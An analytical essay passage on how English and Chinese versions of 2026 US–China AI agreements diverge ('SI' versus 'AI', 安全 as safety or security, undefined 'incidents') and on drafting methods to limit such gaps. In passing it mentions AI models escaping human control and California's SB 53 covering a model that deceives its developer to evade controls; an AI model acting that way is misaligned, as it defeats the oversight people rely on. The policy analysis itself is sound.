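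Even a good translation doesn't settle what counts as control. An officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation to launch is arguably in control of the decision in both languages. If the governments disagree about such a case, comparing the Chinese with the English won't help them, because they will be disagreeing about what they meant by the word.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

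The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society. When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two sides agreed to talk about AI again. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes this as an agreement "to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI", reusing the 2023 label for a dialogue that had since lapsed. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* refers to intergovernmental talks on AI *governance*.

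Talks on "governance" could cover laws, standards and the role of the UN, while a dialogue "on AI" could cover anything, including export controls on chips. Neither phrase specified what the talks would be about. The difference in wording probably reflects a journalist's summary more than a dispute, and it had no known effect.

Outside observers had their own expectations for the talks. The Asia Society called the coming meeting an "AI Safety Dialog" in the title of its piece. Fudan University saw the summit as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, which is closer to China's approach in 2024. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner, expected the first meeting to work on defining basic terms, such as "frontier AI model."

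The two countries also differed on who needed the talks. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for them because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead in AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. A government has little reason to adopt the other side's term for a danger if it believes the other side is the source.

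### "SI" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list of eight results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI items from both governments. The next table compares them with the Chinese original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

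| Element | White House | China's English list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 (Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua, "China–US AI dialogue") |
| Its status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" | 同意建立 (tongyi jianli, "agree to establish") |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 (rengong zhineng xiangguan fengxian he huiyi, "AI-related risks and benefits") |
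| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 (jinnian shiyiyue, "in November this year") |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 (rengong zhineng shijian de goutong qudao, "communication channel for AI incidents") |

The two English versions are too similar for translators to have produced them independently. China's English list is closer to the White House text than to the Chinese in two details. Both English texts have "the next exchange", while the Chinese has 下次对话 (xiaci duihua, "the next dialogue"), and both use "bilateral" for the channel, a word absent from the Chinese item.

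Xinhua's publication times support this. On the evening of 26 September, Xinhua published a looser English summary, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). It uses "the next round" and "AI-related incidents", phrases that a journalist translating from Chinese would be likely to write. Three hours later, Xinhua published the full list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which follows the American wording almost exactly.

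The difference between "SI" and "AI" has two likely explanations. Negotiators may have shared an English draft, and one government changed the technology's name before publishing it. Or Chinese officials may have edited the White House text, which had been public for about ten hours. Either way, somebody replaced one term with the other on purpose, so the difference is a political choice, not a translation problem.

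Other differences in the items are small. "Established" suits a fact sheet about a president's achievements, while "agree on the establishment" is more exact if the arrangements were unfinished. The Chinese list uses 惠益 for "benefits", a word used in the UN's biodiversity convention for benefits that countries are supposed to share. In his meeting with Trump, Xi had used 收益 (shouyi), which often means a financial return. The choice of 惠益 may therefore reflect China's view that poorer countries should gain from AI too, but English readers see "benefits" for both words.

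### What "super intelligence" refers to

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people's abilities in almost every field. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial". His term would presumably cover even a spam filter, which no researcher would call superintelligent.

The ChinaTechNews report contains both meanings. In the White House's phrase "SI incidents", SI means AI. A few paragraphs later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accuses AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning something far more powerful than today's ordinary products.

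If officials apply Trump's meaning of "SI", which is all AI, the American and Chinese items cover the same technology. If somebody later applies the researchers' meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would be much narrower than one for "AI incidents". For example, it would exclude the incident involving the maintenance agent in the invented power cut, which is an AI incident by any standard.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said that Xi himself had agreed to the term, according to Webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026).

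China's list contains no such agreement. On 26 September, the state broadcaster asked a Foreign Ministry spokesperson about the American wording. According to the Chinese text carried by the news site ifeng (2026), the spokesperson replied that China 尊重美方的提法 (zunzhong Meifang de tifa). 提法 means a way of putting something, and in Chinese politics it often refers to the approved wording for an idea. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) translates the reply as "respects their choice of the term". ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) translates it more literally as "respects the U.S. formulation". More importantly, both translations attribute the term to the United States.

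The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to anything. If Xi had agreed that both countries would use the term, the simplest reply would have been to say so. Instead, the spokesperson kept using 人工智能 and suggested that the parties could discuss it further and "seek consensus", which implies that they had not yet reached one. Xi may have told Trump that he had no objection to the American name, and Trump may have taken this for agreement. The public record is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

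The 2026 exchange somewhat resembles that of 1979, when the United States acknowledged a Chinese position without, in its own view, adopting it. In 2026 the roles were reversed, and China respected an American term without adopting it. But this time the Chinese government translated its own reply faithfully, so readers in both languages can see that it conceded little.

Chinese officials have kept using "AI" since then. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue exchanges through the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He used the 2023 label rather than the one China itself had published two days earlier. There is no sign that the disagreement over the name delayed the talks or the channel.

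In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States was "establishing a new dialogue with China on SI". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, keeps "SI" in the quotation and adds "superintelligence" in brackets, but uses "AI" in the headline. In Sputnik's Chinese report of the speech, Bessent speaks of 人工智能新一轮对话 (rengong zhineng xinyilun duihua), "a new round of AI dialogue", so readers of that report would not learn that he had said "SI".

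### "By November" and the number of meetings

The White House's wording, "by November", normally allows an earlier meeting, but English speakers disagree about whether it includes November itself. China's wording, "in November", means during that month. A meeting on 20 October would therefore have satisfied only the White House's wording, while one on 20 November would clearly have satisfied China's but only arguably the White House's.

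The governments probably had the same date in mind. Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, reported on 21 September that Bessent expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in November. The White House may have used "by" loosely, or to leave room to move the date. Sputnik's Chinese report on the fact sheet translated the wording as 11月前 (shiyiyue qian, "before November"), which contradicts the Chinese government's list. This is a translation divergence, but it came from a news agency and had no known effect.

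Official statements and press reports describe different meetings as the first. China had called Geneva the first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue. In September 2026, its Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held the first dialogue on AI *under the trade consultation mechanism* during a round of trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. That explains why both governments then referred to a "next" exchange in November. The Express Tribune, however, wrote that the first talks would take place in November.

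Bessent's "new dialogue," Sputnik's Chinese "new round," and Xi's remark at the White House that the two sides could *continue* their AI dialogue all reflect the same uncertainty. A new round of the old dialogue might keep the Geneva agenda, including global governance and American restrictions. If the dialogue were new, the two sides would have to negotiate an agenda, which Washington might prefer.

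The choice of officials suggests that the new mechanism was new in practice. Bessent leads for the Americans. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation in 2024, but on 8 October, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

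### What the incident channel would cover

Both governments describe a channel for "incidents" without putting "safety" or "security" before the word. The Chinese wording is 人工智能事件 (rengong zhineng shijian, "AI incidents"), without 安全. This avoids the main problem with the invented treaty clause, whether or not the negotiators intended it.

Journalists and experts used the word that the official texts omit, "safety" or 安全 (anquan). CBS News ran the headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Samm Sacks of New America told ThePrint that the two sides could jointly monitor "AI safety incidents". Before the summit, Sing Tao wrote of an "AI 安全 dialogue" and of communication about 安全事件 (anquan shijian, "安全 incidents"). An American reader of CBS might conclude that the channel excludes stolen models, and a Chinese reader of Sing Tao might conclude that it includes them, but the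 official texts support neither conclusion.

Without an adjective, "incident" is very broad. It could cover the fatal power cut, the stolen weights and the chatbot's banned answer from the earlier example, as well as a delivery robot falling into a canal. Berkowitz immediately noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Public comments have since given some indication of what it might be for:

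- Bessent speaks of warnings about "serious incidents", which adds a threshold that is missing from both published items. He has also said that future talks could cover responses to autonomous agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.
- People involved on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, only that time had been short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. In the account's own analysis, both sides would need prompt information if a model escaped or people lost control of it.

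Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives more procedural detail than anything Bessent has said in public. The account calls on the two sides to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls on them to agree on what counts as 重大风险 (zhongda fengxian, "major risk") and 严重失控 (yanzhong shikong, "serious loss of control"), because different definitions would make further cooperation impossible.

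That order of work makes sense because American and Chinese experts have already defined loss of control differently. But these proposals come from the account and are not a government position. It is hard to imagine either government accepting a penalty for failing to report an accident in its own laboratories.

Bessent and Yuyuan Tantian both mention systems that escape human control. Misuse of AI is prominent in Bessent's examples but absent from Yuyuan Tantian's examples of what to report, although Xi has also called for the two countries to guard against it. Neither Bessent nor Yuyuan Tantian mentions a foreign intelligence service copying a model, though Bessent's concern about non-state actors might cover theft by criminals.

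These differences in wording may reflect different agendas, but they have had no known effect yet because the rules for the channel are not public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments call it a "communication channel", while Sing Tao called it an emergency hotline and others compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The word "hotline" suggests that someone is always ready to answer, which neither government has promised.

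### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that this meeting would advance the SI dialogue. According to the longer account of his speech in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

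In China's English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and keep it under human control. The account does not mention SI or a round of the dialogue. "Safety risks" is probably the usual translation of 安全风险 (anquan fengxian), so the original may be broader than the English.

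The US and China have switched positions on using the word "safety" since 2023. At Woodside that year, the White House wanted to improve AI safety, and China's list did not use the word. In autumn 2026, the White House item on AI did not mention "safety", while Chinese officials were using the word in English. Politics explains this change more than translation does. The Trump administration had already removed "Safety" from the name of the American institute that tests models, and China had learned that foreigners used the phrase "AI safety".

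"Human judgment" and "human control" also differ, as they do in the talks on autonomous weapons, where American policy prefers "judgment". The Chinese wording has varied. In the September meeting with Trump, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported it, Xi spoke of keeping human 管控 (guankong, "management and control") over AI technology, which is looser than the 控制 of the Lima statement. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of Xi's public remarks in Washington uses "human control" in English. Both men were speaking in general terms, so it would be a mistake to read too much into their wording. The wording would matter if officials copied it into rules about who must be able to switch off a model.

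Sources agree less about what the leaders decided in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report on a market news site, says they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua mentions communication and coordination but no guardrails. BigGo Finance also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump uses the term for all AI, so his remark doesn't show whether he and Xi discussed machines more capable than people or AI in general.

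It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, as no confirmed account of it had appeared by early December. On 24 November, the financial news outlet Caixin published an article in which Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to what Bessent had promised. The article's photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November. It is also unclear whether officials would have labelled the talks "AI" or "SI".

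### What separate wordings gain and cost

Some diplomats regard differences like these as useful, because two governments that cannot agree on a word can each publish their own and proceed with what they do agree on. Xi used a familiar Chinese formula for this approach when he arrived at the White House, saying that the two countries could "seek common ground while shelving differences".

In the September item, separate statements let Trump tell Americans that the world was adopting his name for the technology, while Chinese officials did not have to explain to their own public why they had renamed a whole industry. Apart from the name, the two English texts describe the dialogue and the channel almost identically. A single joint statement would have required one side to accept the other's name, possibly for no important gain, or both sides to leave out the AI item.

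The approach also let both governments publish their results within a day of the end of the visit, and the spokesperson's reply kept an argument about the name from becoming the main news. The tradeoff may have been worthwhile, since the two sides had only one sentence on AI to show from the previous administration.

Nobody outside the talks can establish exactly what the governments agreed. The White House reported an agreement on the name, China declined to confirm it, and there is no joint text. If an American official later accused China of abandoning the agreed term, or a Chinese official said the United States had invented the agreement, each could cite a government document in support.

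The difference between "SI" and "AI" hardly matters as a matter of naming, because officials on both sides know that the terms refer to the same technology and can keep using different labels for years. Differences matter more when the wording determines what somebody has to do. "Serious incident" and "loss of control" sound more settled than "super intelligence", but the governments have not publicly defined either term, and a difference in meaning would determine whether one government calls the other.

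The harmless name "SI" could still cause confusion in an emergency. Suppose an American official sends a warning about an "SI incident" at a power company. A translator who has followed the talks will write 人工智能事件 ("AI incident"). Translation software, or a tired colleague, may write 超级智能事件 (chaoji zhineng shijian), and the officer on duty in Beijing will read that the Americans have had an incident with a superintelligence.

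## How drafters can prevent or limit divergence

Drafters can limit divergences by listing the events a text covers. If the two governments had already listed the events that justify a warning, an officer in Beijing who received a warning about an "SI incident" could ignore the label. Drafters can also name a prevailing text, draft in both languages at once, use separate Chinese terms, agree on a glossary, correct mistakes after adoption, and compare versions by machine.

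### Listing the covered events

Drafters can list the events a clause covers instead of relying on the words "safety" and "security". The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war requires each to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. This wording covers a technical fault, a rogue officer and an event whose cause is not yet known. Russian, like Chinese, has one word for safety and security, but this doesn't make the clause ambiguous because it uses neither concept.

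Unexplained events may be common with AI. Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua CISS, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

The invented duty to report a "serious AI safety incident" could define the phrase as any of these events:

- the behaviour of an AI system kills someone, whatever the cause;
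- someone obtains, without permission, the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- the people responsible for an AI system try to stop it and fail for more than an hour.

Drafters could also add that the content of speech is not in itself an incident. The parties would then have to report the fatal power cut and, if the model was large enough, the stolen weights, but not the banned answer. The choice of "safety", "security" or 安全 as the label would matter much less.

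A list can omit events that nobody foresaw. For example, California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents to include certain cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Drafters a few years earlier might not have thought to list such cases. Governments may also refuse to list something they want to keep secret, such as a theft from a military laboratory.

Chinese lists often end with 等 (deng), which can mean "and so on" or mark the end of a complete list, so a translator may be unsure whether the list is open. A drafter who wants an open list can write 包括但不限于 (baokuo dan bu xianyu, "including but not limited to") instead.

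An open list can still be unclear. According to Tsinghua CISS, China's 2022 working paper says that an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon should meet, "but not be limited to", five characteristics. A government could argue that a weapon with all five is still acceptable because it lacks an unnamed sixth.

### Naming a prevailing text

A prevailing-text clause takes only one sentence and spares an interpreter from having to reconcile the versions. It can also decide a dispute. Under the invented treaty, the parties would probably have to report stolen weights if the Chinese text prevailed, but probably not if the English text did. A government that recognises this will negotiate the clause as a substantive term of the treaty.

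China has a historical reason to resist a clause that makes the English text prevail. Britain imposed the Treaty of Tianjin in 1858, during the Second Opium War, and Article 50 gave the English text precedence if its meaning differed from the Chinese. Chinese historians class the treaty among the "unequal treaties". When the United States and China signed a trade agreement in January 2020, they made the English and Chinese versions equally authentic.

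Drafters can avoid favoring either side's language by writing the authoritative text in a neutral one. Russia and China used Latin for the authoritative text of the Treaty of Nerchinsk in 1689, with Jesuits interpreting for the Chinese side. French would introduce its own ambiguity through its two words for safety and security, though it might seem a natural choice today.

A clause naming one language version as prevailing helps only once somebody notices a difference between versions. Officials may follow the version in their own language for years without learning that another overrides it. The clause also doesn't help when a word is vague in the prevailing language. If the English version prevails but doesn't specify how many deaths make an incident "serious", the parties can still disagree about the number.

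### What AI treaties provide

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives neither its English nor its French text priority over the other. It defines "artificial intelligence system" but not safety or security, although Article 12 mentions "security" and Article 13 is headed "Safe innovation". These omissions may be tolerable in a convention that gives each party wide discretion over how to comply, but they would be riskier in a treaty that required a government to report an event within hours.

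The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that relies heavily on numbers. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That limit would be hard to mistranslate, though the parties would still need to agree on which operations count as training.

The WAICO agreement is the more urgent case because states have already signed it. If Chinese turns out to be one of its authentic languages, its members could still agree on an interpretation of "safe, secure" before anyone relies on the phrase in a dispute.

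### Drafting in two languages at once

Co-drafting requires language specialists to attend while delegates can still change the wording in either language. Canada has drafted its federal laws this way since the late 1970s, with an English-speaking and a French-speaking drafter working together.

Treaty negotiators have used related methods. At the UN conference that produced the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, a group for each of the six languages compared the versions and proposed changes. American and Soviet officials checked the English and Russian texts of their arms control treaties against each other before signing them, a process they called "conforming".

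A Chinese drafter working on the phrase "safe and secure AI" would have to ask what "secure" adds. The delegates might answer that it means protection against attackers, and could then write that in both languages. By the time the UN's translators worked on the 2024 resolution, they could do little to change the English wording.

Co-drafting is slow, and much harder with six languages than with two. It also depends on delegates wanting to resolve the ambiguity. The negotiators of the 1979 communiqué, for example, might not have welcomed a linguist pointing out the mismatch between "acknowledges" and 承认 (chengren).

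### Separate Chinese terms and English in brackets

Zhao's proposal to use 安保 (anbao) for security would give translators separate words for "safe" and "secure". Putting the English word in brackets also distinguishes the two, and readers would not have to learn a new term. Chinese national standards already print an English equivalent beside each term they define.

If the authentic Chinese text of a treaty includes an English word in brackets, as in 安全 (safety), the English word helps to define the Chinese one. A government that refused to let the English text prevail might object to giving English that role even in a single clause. A definition in Chinese would be longer but easier for that government to accept.

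Separate terms also require a translator to know which kind of security the English means. The Chinese title of the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) translates "nuclear security" as 核安全 (he anquan), now the specialists' term for nuclear safety. But 核安保 (he anbao), which refers to physical protection, would not have been right either, because the book covers arms control, deterrence and nuclear testing, and "security" in its title mainly concerns relations between states.

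The book's Chinese library record lists it under 核工程-安全技术 (he gongcheng – anquan jishu), "nuclear engineering – safety technology", where a student of arms control might never look. This is a small example of what Zhao fears, that 安全 misleads people when it enters a database without its context.

### What the nuclear glossaries achieved

Two groups of scientists, one at the US National Academy of Sciences and one at a Chinese peace association, produced the 2008 glossary. They had been meeting for almost twenty years and had found that interpreters alone could not prevent misunderstandings. They began planning the glossary in April 2006. The Chinese group prepared an initial list of terms, the two sides negotiated by email and at meetings, and reviewers in both countries checked the result.

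The National Academies sorted about 1,000 terms into three classes:

- Most had an obvious equivalent, so the editors simply paired them.
- Some had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other. For these the two sides wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages.
- Others had several meanings even within one language, for example among soldiers and diplomats. The editors listed the different meanings, often under a single agreed translation.

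This division of labour also makes sense for AI. "Neural network" needs only an equivalent term in the other language. "AI safety" belongs in both of the harder classes, because the Chinese term can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and English speakers disagree about whether "safety" includes protection against attacks.

According to the National Academies, the scientists' work led to the official glossary of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Governments work more slowly. The P5 Working Group, which proceeded by consensus, took from 2019 to 2021 to add 60 terms, while the scientists had produced their 1,000 in about two years. This comparison slightly overstates the difference in speed, since most of the scientists' terms needed no definition.

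The five governments made their task easier by taking many of their joint definitions, including the one for nuclear safety, word for word from the International Atomic Energy Agency. No AI agency has comparable authority, but drafters could start with the definitions of safety and information security in ISO standards.

Even a joint glossary needs checking. In the definition of nuclear safety, the Chinese version translates "risks" in "undue radiation risks" as 危险 (weixian, "danger"), although another entry translates "risk" in "risk reduction" as 风险 (fengxian, "risk"). In the foreword, the English, French and Russian versions give 60 as the number of *new* terms, while the Chinese version gives it as the total number of entries. Both can be true if every entry is new.

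The governments also limited the glossary's legal effect by stating in its foreword that it does not change the meaning of any term in an agreement. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, but this disclaimer makes that intention hard to show. If negotiators want a glossary to bind them, they should attach it to the treaty and say that its definitions apply.

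### The parallel AI glossaries

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they compared definitions of six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they chose to compare what each government's agencies had published, to avoid the "lowest common denominator" of a shared definition.

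The American side released its first set of terms in August 2024, nine more in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese side published its own sets in parallel. The next table paraphrases both sides' definitions of two terms, as Brookings and Tsinghua CISS give them.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The US military's AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the military tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them | A system works consistently towards its intended goals, has some resistance to malicious attacks, and has a fallback for severe problems |
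| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to the people who interact with it | People can clearly understand how a system makes decisions, uses data and behaves, but transparency must not harm national interests or those of stakeholders |

The Chinese definition of reliability includes resistance to attack, which an English-speaking engineer would call security. The UN's Chinese translation of "secure" as 可靠 (kekao, "reliable") therefore seems less careless than it did at first, since a Chinese expert who uses "reliable" in this sense would expect a reliable system to withstand some attacks. The American entry names safety and security separately but defines neither.

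The entries on transparency differ in a way that a dictionary would not show. Both governments would probably want to withhold sensitive information about a military system, but the Chinese definition of transparency includes that exception, so a state could refuse to disclose something and still claim to be transparent. American negotiators would do better to put any exception in a separate clause, where both sides can see what it covers.

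The gap between the two definitions of "loss of control" may be easier to close. Tsinghua CISS acknowledges that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Li Qiang derived the broad Chinese definition from the ordinary meaning of "control" and a passage in TC260's safety framework. That definition is therefore a proposal, and officials could narrow it without abandoning an existing Chinese rule.

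Some differences come from the choice of documents rather than from national thinking. The American entry on reliability is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, so it describes what a department promises to do, while the Chinese entry describes a property of AI systems in general. Comparing two military documents, or two civilian ones, might have shown less disagreement.

Even a plain technical term can be defined differently. In the Chinese glossary, the AI "life cycle" follows an ISO standard and ends with an exit phase, when a system goes out of service. The American version has five steps and ends with continuous training and updates. If a treaty required protection "throughout the life cycle", the Chinese definition would more clearly cover a retired model whose weights are still on a server.

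Parallel glossaries are a good way to find translation divergences, and experts can publish them without asking either government to concede anything. They do not resolve the divergences, however, and Brookings states that its definitions are neither official nor authoritative. Neither its glossary nor the first Chinese set has an entry for "safety" or "security". Entries for these two words would be the most useful additions, particularly if the two sides agreed on which examples each word covers before trying to write a joint definition.

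### Correcting errors after adoption

Article 79 of the Vienna Convention sets out how states correct an error in a treaty they have already adopted. If the treaty has a depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original, the procedure is as follows:

1. The depositary notifies the signatories and parties of the error and the proposed correction, and sets a time limit for objections.
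2. If nobody objects in time, the depositary corrects the text and records the change.
3. If somebody objects, the depositary passes on the objection, and the text stays as it is unless the states reach agreement.

The same rules apply when authentic texts in different languages do not match and the states agree that they should. The corrected text normally replaces the faulty one from the beginning.

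An error here is wording that fails to record what the parties accepted. Errors are usually easy to recognise. In a passage about terrorists learning how to make weapons, the English version of Li's entry has "without insufficient management" where the Chinese means "if people cannot manage it effectively", so the English has one negative too many. The P5 Working Group defines a safety limit in English as the "value of a value of quantity". Both examples come from glossaries, but such wording would be just as clearly wrong in a treaty.

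The Council of Europe could correct the French text of its AI convention, and China could change the Chinese title of the human rights covenant, because the states concerned accepted the changes. There is no error to correct in 人工智能安全事件 (rengong zhineng anquan shijian, "AI 安全 incident"), which is an accurate translation of "AI safety incident", and a government that benefits from the Chinese term's breadth can block any change by objecting. Because corrections apply retroactively, a government might also fear that one would turn past conduct into a breach.

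The parties could instead adopt an agreed interpretation or amend the treaty. Both require the same consent, but they let the parties say openly that they are settling a disagreement, and an amendment can be limited to future events.

### Comparing versions by machine

In 2024 the international lawyer Gazzini proposed using AI tools in treaty interpretation. Drafters could use similar tools before a text is adopted. A language model can match the language versions clause by clause, translate each one back into a common language, and list every translation of a given term. For the UN's AI resolution, such a list would show that 可靠 and 安全 each translate more than one English word.

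Machine translation quality is no longer the main obstacle. In *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), Niklaus and colleagues tested language models on Swiss legal texts, using a collection of more than 180,000 matched passages in the Swiss languages and English. The best general-purpose models translated laws, summaries of judgments and press releases well, while specialised translation systems did well on laws but worse on the summaries. Models have improved considerably since then. But the test did not include Chinese, and it measured translation quality rather than whether two authentic texts created the same duty.

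A fluent translation can hide a divergence. If a model translates 人工智能安全事件 back as "AI safety incident", the two versions appear to match. The user has to ask the model for every plausible meaning of the Chinese term and for events that one version covers and the other may not. A lawyer would then discard the far-fetched answers.

Machine comparison would help small foreign ministries most, because few of them can check six languages. It might also have helped the arbitrators in *Kılıç*, who could not read the Russian text. But a model's answer is not evidence of what the parties intended, and two governments could get different answers from different models. Governments may also be unwilling to give a confidential draft to a foreign company's system, though they could run a downloadable model on their own computers.

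UN translators use translation software called eLUNa, which shows them how colleagues translated similar passages. This saves time and keeps terms consistent, but it may also encourage translators to reuse 安全、可靠 for "safe, secure" without considering whether it fits.

### Which method solves which problem

The table ranks the methods for each problem, with the most useful first.

| Problem | Example | Methods, in order of usefulness | Of little use |
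|---|---|---|---|
| A missing word | Chinese has no general word for safety alone | List of events; separate terms with a binding glossary; drafting in both languages; prevailing text | Correction under Article 79 |
| A vague word | "Serious incident", "frontier AI" | List of events with numerical thresholds; binding glossary; drafting in both languages | Prevailing text |
| A real disagreement | Whether to report stolen models or banned speech | None removes it; parallel glossaries and lists can expose it | Prevailing text, separate terms, machine comparison |

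When a language has no word for a concept, or the word is vague, a list of events is the first choice because it specifies what the parties must do, not just what a label means. A binding glossary is better when the same term appears throughout a long treaty. Drafting in both languages supports either method, since someone must also check the list or the definitions. Machine comparison followed by a correction under Article 79 is best kept for accidental errors, which neither side has reason to defend.

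Disagreements about policy, rather than wording, need a different response. According to a commentary on Tsinghua CISS's website, China argues that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of AI risks. A perfect translation of "risk" would make that dispute easier to follow but would not resolve it. Governments can leave the disputed point out, publish separate statements, or create a body to discuss cases as they arise.

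The United States and the Soviet Union created such a body in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss ambiguous situations under their arms control agreements. The commission had limits. In the 1980s the Americans said that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. Both sides understood the treaty's words well enough, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.
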